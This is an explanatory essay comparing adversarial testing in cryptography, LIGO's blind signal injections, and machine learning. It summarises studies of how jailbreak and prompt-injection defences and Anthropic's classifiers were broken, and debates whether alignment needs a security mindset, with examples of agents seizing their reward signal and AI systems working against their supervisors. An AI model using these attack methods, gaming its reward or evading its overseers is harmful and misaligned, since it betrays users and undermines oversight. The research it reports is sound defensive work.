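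The result matters more for the long term. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them efficient but gives attackers more to exploit. Bernstein had warned about this in June on The cr.yp.to blog (2026), noting that a fast quantum attack breaks a famous encryption system from 2009 when it is built with the structure used in ML-KEM. Anthropic said the new attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in lattices without the structure.

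The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards because existing methods are far more exposed to quantum computers. But the group expects the attack to improve, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE, and wants NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even if they are slower.

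### Blind injections at LIGO

Physicists who think they have detected a gravitational wave have no check like the one cryptographers have when they recover a cipher's key and can see whether it works. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart. Each sends laser light down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, but even a strong wave changes their lengths by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 of the width of a proton. Passing lorries, distant earthquakes and faulty electronics can disturb the detectors far more.

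The field also had an embarrassing false claim in its past. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Weber once reported that his detector and another laboratory's had responded at the same moments, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two sets of records were actually four hours apart, so the pattern he had found could not have been real.

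LIGO used blind injections to plant false signals. A handful of people had permission to secretly move the mirrors at both sites, using the same devices that hold them in position, to imitate a passing gravitational wave. They recorded what they had done in a sealed "envelope". Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not whether or when. They agreed not to look at the recordings that would have revealed an injection, and had to treat any promising signal as real until the envelope was opened.

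The first important test went poorly. A signal appeared in September 2007, and after about 18 months of analysis the physicists decided it was too weak to announce as a discovery. They then opened the envelope and learned that colleagues had planted it. A rule strict enough to prevent another Weber affair might also have made them reject a real wave.

### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010 LIGO and Virgo, its partner in Italy, recorded a much stronger signal. Software picked it out within minutes, and the collaboration asked astronomers to point telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. That area included the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called the signal the Big Dog. It looked as if it came from two very dense objects, at least one of them a black hole, spiralling into each other.

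The analysts had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a match between detectors. They shifted the record from one site by several seconds relative to the other. A gravitational wave crosses from one LIGO site to the other in at most 10 milliseconds, so any match in the shifted records had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts gave them the equivalent of thousands of years of noise from a few months of data. They concluded that noise would produce a signal like the Big Dog less than once in 7,000 years.

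Harry Collins, a sociologist who has followed the field since the 1970s, describes a long argument about one step in this calculation. When the analysts shifted the records, the Big Dog's own trace at one site sometimes lined up with ordinary noise at the other. The physicists called these matches "little dogs". If the signal was real, leaving them in overstated the noise. But taking them out meant assuming that the signal was real, which was what the physicists were trying to determine. Neither choice was obviously right, and they might have given the question less attention if everyone had known it was an exercise.

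The collaboration wrote a full paper and argued over how strongly its title should claim a detection. In March 2011 several hundred members met in Arcadia, California, and approved the paper. The leaders then opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake.

The exercise had tested almost everything from the mirrors to the wording of the paper. It could not test whether a real gravitational wave would move the mirrors as Einstein's theory predicts, because devices that push the mirrors had produced the signal. It also tested only whether the physicists would accept a good signal, so they had to use the shifted records to check whether they might accept noise.

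### Could somebody have faked the first detection?

On 14 September 2015, days before the upgraded detectors were due to begin their first official observing run, a strong signal reached the detector in Louisiana and, about seven milliseconds later, the one in Washington state. Marco Drago, a young physicist in Hanover, Germany, saw the automatic alert. The signal looked so clean that he and a colleague checked whether it was an injection, and many others assumed it was a blind one. The leaders soon told the collaboration that it was not, because the blind injection system was not yet running.

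A hoax was still possible. Years of planting signals had shown that people could do it, and an insider with a grudge or an outsider who had broken into the computers might have done it without permission. In the inquiry, which Collins describes in *Gravity's Kiss* (2017), specialists who knew the detectors well considered how they would have faked a signal themselves.

One way to fake the signal was to send commands to the mirrors through the control software, as an authorised injection does. But the system records such commands, and the investigators found none that could explain the signal. Altering the data afterwards would have been difficult because LIGO constantly adjusts its mirrors to hold them steady, so a real disturbance leaves matching traces in many recordings. A forger would have had to change all of them consistently at both sites.

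A hidden electronic device wired directly into the equipment was the hardest method to rule out, because it could have bypassed the software records. The hoaxer would have needed access to both sites, a convincing waveform, exact timing, and detailed knowledge of how each newly upgraded detector was responding that week. Very few people, if any, knew enough to do this alone. The investigators found no sign of a hoax and concluded that one would probably have taken several insiders working together.

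This is a strong argument but not a proof, because it depended partly on trusting colleagues, and the people best qualified to judge whether a hoax was possible were also among those best qualified to carry one out. By the time the collaboration announced the discovery in February 2016, it had recorded another signal, on 26 December 2015, which a hoaxer would also have had to fake while everyone was on the alert. Much better evidence came in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging and other instruments made observations that nobody could have planted by tampering with LIGO. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later, and telescopes around the world then found the glowing debris.

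### Who gains from finding the flaw

People who break ciphers often benefit from it. Beullens won an award for the paper on Rainbow, and Castryck and Decru's program solved a challenge with a $50,000 prize. Many attackers had also entered schemes of their own, so a break could remove a competitor. These incentives meant that NIST only had to publish the designs and give people time to attack them, without persuading anyone to be suspicious.

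LIGO's physicists had the opposite incentive. Anyone who found a fatal flaw in the discovery paper would have deprived its roughly one thousand signatories, including themselves, of the discovery of a lifetime. In Weber's day, rival groups with their own detectors were eager to check his claims. By 2010 LIGO and Virgo were pooling their data and publishing together, which made them more sensitive but left no independent group able to contradict them. Blind injections partly made up for this, because a member who raised doubts might be saving the collaboration from embarrassment instead of undermining a real discovery.

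The planted signals worked only because hundreds of members had agreed to be deceived, accepting that they might spend months on a fake and that astronomers might waste telescope time on it. A cipher contest needs no such consent from the designers' colleagues, and its attackers can keep working for as long as the cipher is in use.

LIGO later released the data around its discoveries, which let outsiders criticize its work too. In 2017, physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used the data to argue that the noise at the two sites was suspiciously similar at the time of the first detection. Other researchers repeated the analysis and did not find the problem, but the critics had been able to look for it without joining the collaboration or asking permission.

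## Testing defences for machine-learning systems, 2013 to 2026

An image classifier is a program that has learned from examples to name what a picture shows. In 2013 two research groups showed that they could make one fail by changing a picture so slightly that people would not notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since published many defences, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined closely.

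To make an adversarial example, an attacker with a copy of the classifier computes its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image file would reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The attacker shifts all the numbers slightly in those directions, trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats the process a hundred times or more. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects of thousands of changes add up.

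A standard test uses 10,000 small photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). A good classifier has an average accuracy of about 95%, meaning it names about 95% of the photographs correctly. Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most 8 steps on a scale of 256, which leaves the picture looking the same. Each number can then take up to 17 values, so a photograph has up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, permitted versions. Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph only if the classifier gets every version right. Suppose that, for each photograph it names correctly, the classifier gets one version in 10^100 wrong. Random testing would almost certainly miss these errors, and average accuracy would stay at 95%. But each of those photographs would have up to about 10^3,680 misclassified versions, so worst-case accuracy would be zero.

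Classifiers that beat people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing under attack, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Since nobody can check every version of a picture, researchers usually estimate worst-case accuracy by attacking the classifier themselves, and the estimate is too high if their attack is weak.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier and had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient, which the usual attack follows to find pictures that fool the classifier. For example, a defence might clean up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient before passing it to the classifier.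 The usual attack then fails, but pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

The attackers got around this easily. A cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so they computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Where a defence altered pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, and several of the broken classifiers got no attacked pictures right. The remaining two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of them still got 47% of attacked photographs right, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its designers' claims.

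Spoiling the gradient is what Yudkowsky would call ordinary paranoia, since it blocks one way of searching for mistakes but leaves the mistakes in place. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on combinations of weak defences, which proved not much stronger than their parts. Pictures that fooled one detector often fooled others too, so the combinations did not provide defence in depth, which requires layers that fail for different reasons.

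Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers began to treat a defence without the signs as proven sound.

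The better lesson was to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. Almost no papers on defences included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

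Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to the new one. One team's own version of a standard attack left out a usual step and worked poorly. Another team's mistake was harder to spot. Its defence had a separate detector for each category of picture, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the category that the classifier had wrongly chosen. The team's attack wasted effort on the other detectors. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, the defence's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

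Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the 2018 study is a fairer guide to how often defences failed. The 2020 study is more useful for showing how designers came to overrate their work. Its attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the designers' own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on broken defences were partly to blame for this overrating, because those papers described the attack that finally worked and left out the failed attempts that led to it.

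Designers also have a reason to stop attacking their own defences early, because a successful attack means they have to start again instead of publishing. None of these studies measured how much this incentive matters, but it would help explain why capable people missed simple attacks on their own work.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers then turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a message that gets a model to answer anyway. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. The model may follow them and, for instance, send out the user's private data.

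*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against these two problems. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences added instructions to the model, some trained it on known attacks, and others filtered its inputs or outputs. The remaining two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

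The automated attacks mostly worked by trial and error. A program proposed a piece of text, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The table shows some of the results for prompt injections against one model, MetaSecAlign, whose makers had trained it to ignore injected instructions.

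| Protection added to the model | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% |
| Marking which text to trust | 1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 4% | 99% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 4% | 95% |
| PIGuard, another filter | 0% | 64% |
| MELON, which compares two runs | 0% | 84% |

Every protection in the table helped against the fixed attack, but the first three made almost no difference against the adaptive one. On another model, the attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about MELON's design, and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

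Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. In the 29 cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them worked on each case and the search ran only once.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break the defences, which is a harsher test than most defences face in daily use. They accept that filters are still worth having against careless attackers. The results also depended on the underlying model. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. But a determined attacker needs only one success, and the designers had claimed much stronger protection than these results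 show.

### Why weak tests survived

Nasr and colleagues say that testing had got worse since 2020, and they think the field forgot what it had learned from images. Part of the reason is that language models take more resources to attack. Following the gradient is a reliable way to attack an image classifier and takes little computation, but text consists of separate words that cannot be shifted by a tiny amount. One well-known automated attack on language models takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a single short string. Skilled human attackers do better, but hiring them is expensive.

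Many researchers therefore tested their defences on published collections of old attacks. Using a shared collection takes little effort and lets researchers compare results between papers. But designers often train their defences on similar attacks, so a defence can score well because it has in effect learned the answers.

Peer review did not catch the problem, as leading conferences had accepted all of the defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies. Reviewers read a paper and may check its reasoning, but finding these flaws required building a new attack for each defence. The way researchers earn credit probably contributed too, because a broken defence stays on its designers' list of publications, whereas a broken cipher drops out of NIST's contest. Carlini co-wrote all three main studies, which suggests that the field depended on a few people to break defences.

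Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute more of the slow progress to the problem itself. Companies change their models without announcing it, so one team may be unable to repeat another's test. Nobody has found a useful limit on what an attacker may type, comparable to the limit of 8 steps for pictures. Rando and colleagues concede that newer models are harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They also suggest a more favourable explanation, that researchers moved from artificial problems to real ones, which are harder. That would explain the slow progress, but it does not justify testing a new defence against old attacks.

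### Paying outsiders to attack

The best evidence that a defence can hold up comes from the AI company Anthropic, which paid strangers to attack its constitutional classifiers. These filters are designed to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate many harmless and harmful conversations, and the researchers train the filters on them. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can cut it off.

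*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and told them how the system was built. They had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

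This is a far harder test than most academic defences have faced. However, the prototype tested also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so nobody could have used it in practice. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the paid attackers had not tested it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that only universal jailbreaks counted, since a method that gets answers to some of the questions also reveals a gap. Anthropic's researchers reasoned that an amateur building a weapon would need help with many steps in a row. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapon took ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker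 cannot fill the gaps from other sources, and Sharma and colleagues present their own version only as an illustration.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-question jailbreak challenge to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part over a week. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

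Anthropic kept paying people to attack the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 serious flaws in the earlier design over 695,000 attempts. Four of these let attackers get answers to every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many attacks disguised the answer to look harmless to a filter that checked it without the question, so Anthropic's researchers built one that checks the two together. They also added a first check, based on the model's internal calculations, that needs very little computing power and passes only suspicious conversations to the more demanding filter.

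The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about four serious flaws on average in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

A footnote in the same paper gives a stronger reason for caution, because it suggests that bounty hunters' failures are weak evidence about what the best attackers can do. An intermediate version survived 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme without a universal jailbreak that matched an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

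Filters also protect only the conversations they cover. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic admitted in its own risk report that its biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months, so nobody had to defeat the filters in those exchanges.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also worried about jailbreaks that unlock its models' hacking skills. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) reports that one had led the government to ban its Fable model. When the model returned in July with stronger protections, Anthropic offered rewards for new jailbreaks of this kind. It grades each one by how easy it is to find and automate and by how many abilities it unlocks, so partial failures carry some weight. Such rewards help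 only if the company acts on the reports. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) published a researcher's unconfirmed complaint that one reported bypass still worked and that Anthropic had not answered emails about it.

### Why ciphers last longer

In a 2020 essay on Schneier on Security, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier compared the field to the codebreaking of the 1990s. New cryptographic designs were also broken soon after publication then, but the science eventually settled down. He expected machine learning to do the same, but it had not by late 2025. In cryptography, attackers broke nearly half the entries in NIST's post-quantum contest, but AES has lasted 25 years. No defence for machine learning has a comparable record. The closest is training on adversarial examples, which withstood the attacks in the 2018 study but still left the classifier wrong about more than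 half of the attacked photographs.

One explanation is that nobody can say exactly what a correct output is. "Harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando and colleagues point out, whereas a forged signature either passes the check or fails it. Researchers therefore usually ask another language model to judge the answers, and attackers can fool that model too. In Anthropic's first bounty test, the highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right topics. Defenders of a running system have a similar difficulty. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that they often cannot tell whether a strange input is an attack or just something new.

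This explanation is incomplete, because defences have failed even where success is easy to define. In the photograph test, everyone knows the right answer and the limit on changes, but researchers have not solved the problem after more than a decade. Many prompt injections also have a clear result, since the assistant either sends the attacker's email or does not.

Another difference, probably at least as important, is that cryptographers choose every operation in a cipher, so they can study each one and add extra rounds as a margin of safety with little drawback. A machine-learning system gets its rules from training, and nobody can list them. The closest thing to an extra round is a stricter filter, and the one in Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Some defences come with a proof, including two that Athalye and colleagues left out of their study, but such proofs typically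 cover only small changes of a stated kind.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a group of defences because their attacks were certain to fail in most of the test cases. In these systems, the assistant settles its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in an email or web page can add to the list. This is close to deep security, since the designer no longer has to assume that the model will recognise an attack. Several members of the team had helped design one such system, so they were not neutral, but they acknowledged that it suits only tasks whose steps are known in advance. It does not suit a task such as carrying out the requests in an email, because the assistant has to read the email before it can decide what to do.

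## The dispute over whether AI alignment needs a security mindset, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 researchers have argued about whether AI developers should be as suspicious of a model itself as they are of the people and programs that attack it. The dispute is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Yudkowsky thinks that any system that searches hard enough for ways to reach its goal will find the gaps in its designers' plans, much as an attacker would. His critics think that training a model is not a contest with an opponent, and that applying habits from computer security leads people to misunderstand it.

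### The argument from optimisation

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an AI system to dislike anyone. It rests on optimisation, which means searching through many options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a reference article that develops the argument, supplies most of the following steps:

1. Developers give a system a measure of success, such as a reward, and the system looks for whatever scores highest.
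2. The developers expect the highest-scoring option to be the one they want. In effect they are claiming that every other option scores lower, including options they have never thought of.
3. A weak search finds mostly familiar options, for which the claim tends to be true.
4. A stronger search also reaches rare and strange options. If one of them scores higher than the intended option, the system chooses it.
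5. Good behaviour from weak systems is therefore poor evidence about strong ones, and a design should be safe however capable the system becomes.

Suppose one option in a million exploits a flaw in the measure and outscores every honest option. A system that tries a thousand options at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while one that tries ten million will almost certainly find it, even though the flaw and the developers' instructions are the same.

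Arbital's main example is AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its creators would train it by controlling the reward signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. AIXI would still be following its design, which contains no goal other than reward.

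In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that rewarding a system for learning to compress its observations would lead it to do science and make art. Science reveals patterns that make observations easier to compress. But the system would earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

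Both examples concern idealised agents that maximise a single quantity, and nobody could build AIXI because it would need unlimited computation. The examples show that a plausible measure can have a disastrous maximum, but they do not show that real training would produce a system that tries to reach it.

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky applied the argument to a practical design question. He had proposed measuring how fast a growing AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that designers should not have to guess. In his view, if rapid improvement turned out to be possible and the system would then cause harm, its designers had written the wrong code.

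Having an operator watch the system and press a stop button works only if the operator reacts faster than trouble develops. Yudkowsky would instead have the system suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that it is safe even if the improvement takes a millisecond. More generally, he advises developers never to run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, rather than running it and trying to make sure it fails.

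The suspending design removes the assumption about speed but assumes that the system measures its own improvement correctly. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks a faulty measurement is a better problem to have than a system that causes harm while working as intended. He may be right, but a capable system might affect the measurement, so the measurement needs the same scrutiny.

### Pope's objection

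Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who at the time put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, gave the fullest reply. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that computer security is an unusual field and that there is no reason to expect its intuitions to work elsewhere. He thought machine learning was as odd in its own way as quantum mechanics, and gave examples:

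- Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. Salts, for instance, become almost useless if a programmer adds them after hashing the passwords instead of before.
- Researchers can train copies of a model on different tasks, record how each copy's internal numbers change, and add the changes together to get a model that is good at several tasks. They can also subtract a change to make the model worse at a task.
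- Doubling the size of a model usually works without other adjustments, and larger models tend to be more robust. Doubling a rocket's fuel tank at random will probably blow it up.

These are good reasons to distrust analogies with rockets, but they are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's argument because they concern changes that nobody chose to cause failures. Image classifiers also cope well with random noise, yet an attacker who uses the gradient to alter the pictures can make them fail on almost every one.

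Pope's stronger point was that training has no adversary. Attackers learn to avoid a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, does not adapt to defeat an alignment technique, so one that works 99% of the time keeps working. Pope therefore considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

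A 99% success rate is enough for a developer who can recognise a bad model and train another, but a developer who cannot recognise one, and whose mistake would be irreversible, needs a much lower failure rate. Walske's criteria for nuclear weapons, for example, allowed one premature explosion in a million accidents.

Pope agreed that people attack models after release, but pointed out that the attacks come from users, and that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks of itself. He also thought a model could have good values without resisting every attack, since torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly. Decent people try to avoid being tortured, he argued, and a model that did not want to be jailbroken could likewise take precautions. Finally, he suggested that the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children.

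He also rejected the idea that training a system to do well on a measure makes it want to maximise that measure. Language models, for example, predict text very well but do not seek out text that is easy to predict. If this is right, the AIXI example is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way.

### Whether the system thinks back

One commenter replied that Pope had left AI's intelligence out of his argument. The commenter said that security engineers, unlike ordinary software engineers, deal with systems that can reason about what the engineers do and respond to it, and that a sufficiently capable model is such a system. The commenter asked whether techniques that work while a model is not thinking about them would still work once it was.

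Pope answered that he had meant the laws that govern training, which are not adversaries. He said that if developers did create a misaligned AI, it would be an intelligent adversary and a security mindset would be appropriate, a possibility his essay had already allowed for. He wanted developers to avoid creating a hostile intelligence in the first place, and he noted that Yudkowsky wanted the same but thought it would be much harder than Pope did.

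The commenter accepted that training is not itself an adversary, but still disagreed with Pope about how many combinations of training data and scoring rules would produce an aligned model. The commenter thought almost none would, so developers needed a security mindset to choose well. Pope thought the field had made enormous progress. He cited experiments in which a language model with little pretraining learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples, while one with more pretraining was more likely to learn the rule the examples were meant to teach.

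This exchange narrowed the dispute to two questions that experiments could answer: how often ordinary training produces a model that works against its supervisors, and whether they would notice. In 2023 neither side had good data. Pope's practical rule was not to reward a model for bad actions. He admitted that this was not easy, partly because developers often use a learned scoring system and do not know exactly what it rewards.

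### Asking for a demonstration

Six days before Pope's essay, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc had made a different complaint in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), that security people are too ready to believe alarms. lc gave several reasons. Nobody notices a company that avoids a break-in, so people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. Frightening predictions raise security researchers' salaries and give journalists a story. Beginners can also easily invent attacks that convince an average programmer but fail because the defenders have already thought of them.

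lc compared the result to a chess player who "sees ghosts", meaning attacks that are not on the board, and weakens a good position to stop them. Hackers protect themselves with the slogan in the essay's title, in which POC stands for proof of concept and the two bars mean "or". In polite terms, it tells a critic to demonstrate the attack or leave. A hacker gets no credit for a flaw until someone has made it work.

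lc illustrated the benefit with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. A partygoer warns the programmer of a network service about buffer overflows in C. They guess that an attacker might overwrite the program's own instructions, and agree to make that part of memory read-only. Years later an attacker brings down most of the internet, because the real danger was elsewhere.

In lc's other version, the programmer asks for a demonstration. Eight weeks later, the partygoer returns with a working attack that differs from the original guess. It places new instructions in the stack, the memory that holds a program's temporary data, and overwrites the address the program returns to when it finishes a task. The obvious remedy is to stop the computer from running anything stored in the stack. lc concedes that a clever attacker would eventually get past that too, but the defenders would at least understand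 the problem.

lc regards a language that prevents such overflows as the real solution, and neither conversation leads to one. The story is still a useful warning to admirers of the security mindset, because a person may be right that a system is unsafe but wrong about how, and precautions against an imaginary attack can be useless.

Demonstrations are of limited use when the feared event is a catastrophe. A reviewer of lc's essay did not want to see a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and proposed asking people to provide a demonstration or admit that they were unsure. Deciding whom to believe also differs from deciding whether to go ahead. lc's rule is a sensible way to assign credit among hackers, but it would be dangerous to use it to approve a launch. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA in effect asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that the joint would fail.

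Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, for relying on theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since critics say their own work endangers the world. But they are right to ask what observations would count against the prediction. Step 5 of the argument from optimisation discounts good behaviour by today's systems in advance, which makes that question hard to answer.

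### The specification nobody can write

A related argument concerns high-reliability engineering, the methods used to build systems such as missile guidance and spacecraft. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained that people worried about AI catastrophe had foolishly rejected other professions' safety practices. He wanted hundreds of pages specifying how an AI system should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

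Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He had watched the firm's reliability engineers work but was not one of them.

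Their method, as he describes it, starts with knowing exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. Engineers then build a mathematical model that predicts how the whole device will perform from the properties of its parts. They test the device under heat, cold, vibration and radiation, mainly to compare many measurements with the model's predictions. If a device passes a test but gives unexpected readings, there is something about it that the engineers do not understand.

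Byrnes doubts that anyone could start this process for AGI. He imagines asking an AGI to build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running Amazon's cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable precisely because it could do things its owners could not specify.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks AGI needs something equally rigorous. The solar probe's sensor had to work on its first visit to the Sun, and engineers could not rehearse that visit on Earth. Developers can test AGI in safe conditions, but not in the most important situation, when many such systems first have a real opportunity to take power permanently. Byrnes calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for succeeding at the first attempt in a very new situation. He suggests that a specification might describe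 an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but says he does not know how to write or test one.

Byrnes considered the objection that developers need only list what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argued that a system that follows only the wording of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, and that for a system that follows their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages. The second claim goes too far, because detailed rules can also settle cases about which well-meaning people disagree. But he is right that a longer list does not by itself make a system follow the spirit of the rules.

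He also rejected the idea that gradual progress makes a first attempt unnecessary. If someone fears that a large bomb could ignite the atmosphere, testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful does not show that the large one is safe. That is true if the testers record only whether the air caught fire. But by Byrnes's own standard they would record much more, and temperatures measured in small explosions could have confirmed or contradicted the calculations in LA-602. Gradual testing can help, but only if the testers already have a theory that predicts the measurements.

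### Objections to Byrnes

Several commenters thought Byrnes had looked for reliability in the wrong place. One pointed out that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and requests for weapons, and that these get longer as models improve. People who trust current trends more than abstract arguments will expect the specifications to keep growing.

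Another commenter recommended making small components very reliable, such as by ensuring that a single answer from a language model is safe from certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry, indoor track but might hardly work at all at high speed in cold rain. He distinguished reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in unfamiliar ones, and noted that years of effort had failed to produce a language model that nobody could jailbreak.

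A third suggestion was redundancy. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre are aligned, perhaps they can police the rest, as institutions police unreliable people. This would work well if the systems failed independently, but copies of one model share the same training, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all, the same problem as with Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys.

Troynikov proposed applying reliability engineering to what engineers already understand, such as the computing power and electricity an AI system uses. Engineers could not predict everything an artificial Jeff Bezos would do, but they could build a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to its data centre. This approach resembles Sandia's use of strong and weak links in nuclear weapons.

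The switch is probably the most practical of the proposals, but somebody still has to decide when to use it. Sandia's weak links fail in a fire without anyone's help, whereas a human operator would have to recognise the danger in time and act before the system had spread to other data centres. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the assumption that the operator would recognise the danger in time.

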